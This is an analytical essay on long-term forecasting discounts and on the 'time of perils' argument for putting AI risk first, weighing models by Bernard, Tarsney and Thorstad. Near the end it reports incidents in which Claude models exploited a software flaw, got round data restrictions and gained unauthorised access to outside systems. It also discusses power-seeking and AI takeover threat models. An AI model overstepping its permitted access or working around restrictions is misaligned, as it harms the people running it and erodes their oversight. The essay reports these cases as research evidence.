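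### How far the trial data can stretch

Bernard calls extending the straight line indefinitely a "heroic assumption". His data cover at most 20 years, so the 561-year result extends the line to 28 times that length. Every forecast beyond 12 years comes from a single trial, of deworming in Kenya. Waiting for better evidence isn't practical because, as Tarsney points out, there is no dataset of forecasts more than a century ahead.

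There are also theoretical reasons to doubt the straight line. Tarsney notes that in complex systems, tiny differences in starting conditions can grow very large. If human societies work like this, noise might grow exponentially, at least for a while. Gabaix and Laibson show that exponential growth in noise would produce something close to economists' usual constant yearly discount. Any steady discount makes the far future almost worthless. They consider the assumption behind this result "heroic", though they were thinking about how people imagine future rewards, not about the course of history.

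The slope is also statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bernard thinks more data would probably show an increase, because it would be odd if long-range forecasts were as accurate as short-range ones. But the uncertainty is a reason not to rely only on the central estimate. If there is a 10% chance that noise grows so slowly that it never matters, then the weight, averaged over the possibilities, never falls below about 10%, however distant the year. (This ignores what the size of the signal might reveal about the noise.) Tarsney makes a similar point about discount rates in general: when the right rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate matters most in the far future.

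Another problem is that all the forecasts concern trials of development programmes, which may be unusually easy to predict, so noise could grow faster in other fields. The political forecasts that Philip Tetlock studied became much less accurate within five years, though Tarsney observes that they were still better than chance. Bernard suggests repeating his analysis with data from forecasting sites such as Metaculus or with funders' predictions about their grants. But the grant predictions typically include only one forecast per question, so they wouldn't allow the comparison he used to separate the effect of distance from that of difficulty.

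Bernard chose normal distributions because they make the mathematics simple. With them, the weight on a signal doesn't depend on its size, so a claim of enormous benefits is discounted by the same proportion as a modest one. Many real distributions have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than a normal distribution allows. An enormous signal deserves more weight than his formula gives it if true benefits have fat tails but the noise doesn't, and less if the noise has the fat tails instead. He adds that for somebody who expects AI to go either very well or very badly, a weak signal should mainly change the odds between the two outcomes, which a single normal distribution can't represent.

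### Vasco Grilo's objection

The prior variance describes how large an effect an action might have, before anyone has studied it. Bernard kept it the same for every future year, but Vasco Grilo, commenting on the Rethink Priorities post, called the way it changes over time "a crucial consideration". Grilo thinks his actions could matter much more in 10 years than in 10 million, so he would shrink the prior variance over time. The forecaster would then be more confident that distant effects are close to zero, and would give distant signals less weight than Bernard does. Grilo suspects the weight would fall to 10% in less than 100 years.

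For that to happen, the prior variance would have to halve about every 40 years or faster, if it shrinks at a steady rate and noise grows as Bernard estimated. This is plausible for a cash grant but less so for something like a constitution or a religion. But Bernard writes in his own post that the prior variance probably increases with time, since we know even less about an action's effects in the distant future than in the near future. If it grew only a ninth as fast as the noise, the weight would never fall below 10%. Grilo himself had earlier written that the two probably grow at the same speed, and that there would then be no discount. So the trial data can't settle what may be the model's most important assumption.

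In his reply, Bernard agreed that working out what the priors should be would be valuable, but he was unsure whether this was a crucial consideration. He had adopted a constant variance for simplicity and didn't defend it.

Grilo also suggested a way to handle skewed distributions. If the prior and the signal are both lognormal, so that their logarithms follow normal distributions, Bernard's weights apply to the logarithms. This can make the discount much larger. If the signal is that an action does a million times as much good as a typical one, a weight of 10% reduces the median estimate to 10^0.6, or about four times as much good. But a lognormal quantity can't be negative, so this version leaves out the possibility that an action does harm.

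### When the aim is a lasting change of state

Webb's model fits an action whose effects spread out and become harder to trace, such as a cash grant that may or may not help the recipient's great-grandchildren. People who work on existential risk, however, usually want to get humanity through a dangerous period and into a state that will last. If they succeed, the difference between survival and extinction may be nearly as predictable after 10,000 years as after 1,000.

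Tarsney built his model for this kind of action. He starts with p, the amount by which a grant raises the chance that civilisation exists a thousand years from now. After that, the benefit continues until some event cancels it. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the grant helped to save, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. If such events occur at a rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). In the version where humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the grant is roughly

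p × (value of civilisation per year) / r.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on pandemic research with spending it on public health in poor countries, which he estimates would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. He values civilisation at 6 billion such years annually. For p he uses a deliberately low figure of 2 × 10^−14, which he gets by assuming that all of humanity's work for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and giving the grant its proportional share. With these numbers, the pandemic research is better only if r is below about one in 80 million a year. If humanity settles other stars, so that the value at stake keeps growing, r only has to be below about one in 7,400. The threshold is also very sensitive to p. With a p of 10^−10, and a civilisation on Earth that produces a hundred times as much value, the threshold rises to about one in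 170.

The two models can give very different answers. If r is one in a million, Tarsney's discount leaves more than 99.9% of the value after 561 years, while Bernard's leaves 10%. Over long enough periods, though, Tarsney's discount is stronger. Settling the stars makes value grow roughly with the cube of time. An exponential discount like Tarsney's eventually outweighs that growth, but the discount in Bernard's straight-line case doesn't.

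In the Rethink Priorities post, Bernard responds to this objection by agreeing that some readers may prefer a model like Tarsney's, but says its parameters are much harder to estimate from data. Tarsney doesn't settle on a value for r either, though he thinks it is probably below one in a hundred a year and can't rule out values so small that they would hardly matter over trillions of years. Bernard also argues that his model can represent work on existential risk. Such work slightly raises the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe, and the difference between the world with the work and the world without it is a stream of value over time, like any other benefit.

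This shows that the formula can describe existential risk work, but not that the estimated slope applies to it. If the noise in the trials grew, it was because the effects of cash grants and deworming became harder to predict, whereas extinction is permanent. Forecasting p is harder, and Tarsney's figure for it is an assumption. Bernard's trials are more relevant to p, since they test forecasts of an intervention's effects over the next several years.

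Bernard concludes that people should give a model's long-run estimates less weight than its short-run ones. One example is Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, which compares types of charitable work and sometimes projects billions of years ahead. It can account for uncertainty about its inputs, but not for the possibility that its whole structure is wrong, which Bernard thinks may be the larger uncertainty. Such a model may also build in its creators' prior beliefs. Someone who then combines its output with the same prior would count that prior twice, so the output deserves even less weight than the formula gives it.

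Bernard suggests that his approach could be especially useful for inputs to AI risk, such as computing power, spending and scores on capability benchmarks. Forecasters can extend existing trends in these, much as he extended early trial results, without assuming anything about states that last for millions of years. But he measured noise in impact forecasts, and a forecast of how much computing power AI companies will use is a state forecast. Applying his formula to computing power would therefore require estimating a new slope from past forecasts of it.

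## Does the time of perils argument justify putting AI risk first?

Longtermists can avoid some of the difficulty of forecasting distant effects if humanity will soon enter a lasting safe state. In *Charting the precipice* (2023), Bernard examined an influential argument of this kind. Its proponents claim that existential risk is high now, mostly because of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers never intended. Aligned AI, if people manage to build it, would remove this danger and most others, and help humanity spread beyond Earth. The future would then be so long, large and good that even a small increase in the chance of reaching it is worth more than anything else a donor could fund.

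Bernard concluded that it is reasonable to give this version of the argument a low probability. Anyone who relies on it alone must be willing to act on a small chance of a vast benefit.

### Why high risk isn't enough

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that reducing existential risk often matters less when the risk is higher. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity can then expect (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is 4 if the risk is 20% and 999 if it is 0.1%.

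Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and does nothing about later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of those after it. The programme is therefore worth

f × r × (v/r) = f × v.

If every later century is as dangerous as this one, a programme that halves this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. At 20% there is more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel out. If the programme instead cuts the risk by one percentage point, it is worth a tenth as much at 20% as at 2%.

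Thorstad also considered a model in which the value of each century grows with the square of time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, but 49,950 times if it is 0.2%. So growth strengthens the case for reducing risk mostly for people who think the risk is already low.

The time of perils hypothesis changes the result, because it makes the future after the danger much longer. Say the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls to a lower level, s. The programme is worth roughly

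f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v/s,

plus at most f × v for the dangerous centuries themselves. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, in multiples of the value of the present century.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
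| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(In the text of his draft, Thorstad gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and his own table give 16.)

Reducing risk now has very large value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend but a long life ahead if they survive, and who should therefore put a lot of effort into surviving. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and they would do better to enjoy the time they had.

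Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall in risk, and finds none of them strong enough: humanity might become wiser, richer societies might spend more on safety, or people might settle other planets. Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from all natural causes over the next century at about one in 10,000, out of a total risk of one in six. Thorstad also doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper, and Bernard's report starts with that possibility.

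### The 18 premises

Bernard thinks the argument needs four broad claims, which he splits into 18 premises. The first five come from Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI.

| Broad claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it | (1) People will be able to build advanced AI that plans and acts strategically, at a feasible cost. (2) They will have strong incentives to deploy it. (3) Aligned AI will be much harder to build than misaligned AI. (4) Some misaligned AI will be deployed and seek power. (5) Some of it will permanently disempower humanity. (6) Other risks are significant but won't certainly cause extinction before aligned AI arrives. |
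| Aligned AI will make the risk very low and keep it there | (7) Aligned AI will be able to solve other existential risks. (8) It will also eliminate the risk from misaligned AI. (9) It will stay aligned indefinitely. (10) No bad actor will ever control AI that does what its developers intend. (11) There are no unknown dangers. |
| The future will be long, large and good | (12) Aligned AI will produce a lot of value. (13) Human lives, or those of humanity's descendants, will be good. (14) Animal lives won't be too bad. (15) Digital minds matter, and their lives won't be too bad. (16) Humanity won't meet aliens. |
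| Morality gives this future overwhelming weight | (17) Value adds up across individuals. (18) Future lives count for nearly as much as present ones, or at least don't count for less and less with time. |

On the first claim, Bernard notes that alignment may be easier than people feared, since language models already make sense of vague instructions. He also questions whether misaligned AI will seek power. People usually expect this because of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire power, since power would help it achieve that goal. He found this appealing in theory but saw little evidence of it in the public models of 2023. Even an AI that did seek power might end up like a strong country, with its own interests but unable to dominate everyone else.

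The second claim requires AI to nearly eliminate the other risks and keep them that low. AI might predict the eruption of a supervolcano without being able to stop it. Wars between great powers could be even harder to prevent, especially if AI speeds up arms races. Stopping engineered pandemics might take more surveillance than people will accept. The AI must also stay aligned indefinitely, despite attempts to corrupt it and value drift, in which its aims gradually diverge from people's.

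The argument also requires that a safe future be a good one. People might take factory farming to other planets, or spread ecosystems in which many wild animals suffer. The largest estimates of future value depend on digital minds, because these could use energy more efficiently than humans and travel through space more easily. But it is hard to tell whether a digital mind is conscious, and if such minds have no rights, there will be economic pressure to exploit them.

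The moral premises are just as disputed. Under totalism, which adds up the well-being in every life, a huge happy population has huge value. Other views give less weight to creating new people, or none. A steady yearly discount would again make the distant future almost worthless. Under a flat discount that counted every future life as 1% of a present one, the total could still be enormous.

Commenting on Bernard's report, Michael St Jules pointed out that the stakes could still be very large on a view that rejects totalism and counts only people alive today, because advanced AI might let them live extremely long lives. He added that slowing AI down could be bad on such a view.

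### Multiplying the premises

To illustrate how doubts about the premises combine, Bernard supposed that all 18 were necessary, equally likely and independent. He gave no separate estimates for individual premises. The first three rows of the table use the probabilities from his illustration.

| Probability of each premise | Probability that all 18 are true |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0000000015% |
| 50% | 0.00038% |
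| 75% | 0.56% |
| 90% | 15% |

For 25%, the correct answer is about 1.5 in 100 billion. Bernard's footnote gives a figure 100 times too high.

He acknowledges that this calculation may commit the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making a claim look improbable by dividing it into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. Almost any claim can be made to look improbable this way. The mistake is often to judge each step separately instead of asking how likely it is if the earlier ones are true. For instance, an AI that can prevent engineered pandemics is more likely to be able to stop a misaligned AI too. If each of these premises has a 50% chance, but the second has a 90% chance once the first is true, the chance of both is 45%, not 25%. If every premise in the argument has a 90% chance given those before it, the whole argument has a 15% chance.

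The answer also depends on how many premises the argument is divided into. Giving each of the four broad claims a 50% probability yields 6% for the whole argument. With 18 premises, each would need a probability of about 86% to give the same result. Assigning 50% to each of the 18 is therefore much more sceptical than assigning 50% to each of the four, although both can sound like a way of saying "I don't know".

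The first five premises shouldn't be multiplied with the rest. Taken literally, they mean that AI permanently disempowers humanity, which would rule out the good future. The argument requires only a significant chance of this, and Bernard's summary describes it that way. The joint probability of these five premises is better treated as part of the size of the risk, Thorstad's r. Assigning 75% to each of the other 13 premises gives 2.4%, compared with 0.56% for all 18. Dependence between premises can also lower the joint probability, since if AI is very hard to align, it is probably also hard to keep aligned forever.

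These calculations show that it is easy to defend a low probability without thinking any single premise absurd. They don't establish what the probability is, and Bernard says his own figures "should mean little to you".

Someone who maximises expected value can still accept the case for putting AI risk first if the argument is unlikely to be right. Bernard notes that even a 10% chance that it is right could make existential risk work look far better than other causes, because so many lives would be at stake. The same reasoning still works below 1%, but he thinks people may reasonably refuse to follow it. At the extreme it becomes fanatical, meaning that it favours a tiny chance of an enormous benefit over a certain and substantial one. A donor's own chance of making the difference is even smaller, because a single grant is very unlikely to decide whether humanity gets aligned AI. So someone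 who objects to acting on tiny probabilities would have reason to hesitate even if all the premises were certain.

Bernard writes that he wasn't trying to debunk the argument, and he left open other arguments for the same work. Risk might fall for reasons unrelated to AI. There is also a common-sense case that doesn't rely on a vast future. He thought work on existential risk might be about as cost-effective as work on global health or farmed animals, even if we count only the next few generations.

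### Which premises matter most

Michael Plant, another commenter, thought 18 premises was a lot for a philosophical argument and asked which were the least plausible. Bernard replied that only the four broad claims were really necessary. He was least sure of his probabilities for the second claim, especially for the premises that AI could drastically reduce the other risks, deal with misaligned AI and stay aligned almost indefinitely. The premise that there are no unknown dangers seemed to him the least plausible, though he didn't know how to put a number on it. He agreed with St Jules that the argument works even if AI is the only existential risk, and said he had included the others because people who work on existential risk usually worry about them too.

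St Jules raised several possibilities involving aliens. Bernard answered that if aliens with similar values would settle the same space after humanity died out, human extinction would be a small loss on a totalist view. He admitted finding it "personally uncomfortable" that his priorities might depend on something so abstract and unknowable.

Bernard was surprised that people so rarely distinguish an empty universe from one full of suffering. He suspected that they miss the difference because the term "existential catastrophe" covers both. If beings can suffer much more intensely than they can enjoy life, the worst futures would be far worse than the best ones are good. Preventing futures worse than extinction could then be extremely valuable even if a wonderful future is unlikely, which gives a reason to work on AI that doesn't depend on all 18 premises. But St Jules noted that such work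 generally has different priorities from work to prevent extinction.

One EA Forum reader, replying to the whole CURVE sequence, accepted that reducing existential risk may be overwhelmingly valuable only in a few unlikely scenarios. The reader still favoured maximising expected value and still recommended the work, with a little more hesitation, but mainly objected that the sequence concentrated on extinction. Preventing extinction once doesn't stop it from happening later, so the benefit may not last. Other developments might have permanent effects however they turn out, such as which country first builds very powerful AI, or how well the first conscious machines live before they multiply. The reader called these ideas speculative. They avoid some of the 18 premises, but the idea about which country builds AI first still relies on AI keeping its original values for a very long time, which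 is one of the things Bernard was least sure about.

### What has changed since 2023

Bernard wrote that high costs or technical obstacles might prevent anyone from building AI that can plan and act strategically. Most of that doubt has gone. METR, which tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. On METR's original set of tasks, this length doubled every four months. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Models are weaker where success is a matter of judgement.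 Newsroom America also reported that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Bernard also mentioned a stronger version of this premise, in which AI improves itself. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's own research probably accounted for most of the speedup, according to the summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

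The forecasters Bernard cited did not expect AI to progress as fast as it did. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved on four benchmarks, and subject experts gave 24.6%. For gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

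A newer panel made a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert predicted AI would manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

But Bernard cited the tournament to question whether power-seeking AI would permanently disempower humanity. Its participants thought AI was 10 to 100 times less likely to cause extinction than to cause a global catastrophe. Their errors about benchmarks don't show that they were wrong about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views of long-run risk, so short-run accuracy is little guide to who is right about long-run risk.

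There is also new evidence on whether AI does what its developers intend. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its model Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting round restrictions on data. In most cases, Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Its earlier *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests they had been told were simulations.

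These cases support the premise that alignment is difficult, and they show capable models can have flaws their developers didn't catch in training. They are weaker evidence that deployed AI will seek power, because a model that breaks a rule to finish its task is not necessarily trying to gain influence beyond that task. A habit of getting round restrictions would still be dangerous in a more capable system.

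None of this evidence tests whether AI would disempower humanity permanently, whether aligned AI would keep existential risk low for thousands of years, or whether the resulting future would be good. Rapid progress makes it more likely that AI will be capable enough to tackle other risks, but it doesn't show that such an AI would be aligned. Rapid progress could also shorten the dangerous period, but in Thorstad's model this raises the value of reducing risk only if the risk afterwards is very low. The evidence has mostly strengthened the claim that risk is high now, and the claim Bernard found most fragile remains almost untested.

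### The team that closed

Bernard ended his report by calling for formal models of the time of perils and for the smallest set of assumptions that would support the argument. When a commenter asked whether Rethink Priorities would put even rough numbers on the premises, Bernard's colleague Bob Fischer said the team hadn't committed to more work but would be glad to continue if funding became available.

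Bernard wrote that his cause prioritisation team at Coefficient Giving closed because it "never really achieved product-market fit". Despite its name, the team did little of what most people would call cause prioritisation. The teams that made grants in each area had broad remits, and they knew their fields and the people in them better than his team did. He thought a separate research team worked better in global health and wellbeing, where studying unfamiliar literatures and building quantitative models was more useful.

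His team ended up helping the grantmaking teams with projects and trying to improve how they evaluated grants. The leadership decided that this work wouldn't answer its most important strategic questions, and that the staff could do more good elsewhere. Another Coefficient team, which investigated broader worldview questions, also wound down after its members left for other jobs. Bernard said this left little capacity for pure research in the part of Coefficient that works on catastrophic risks, but that grantmaking there is close to research in practice.
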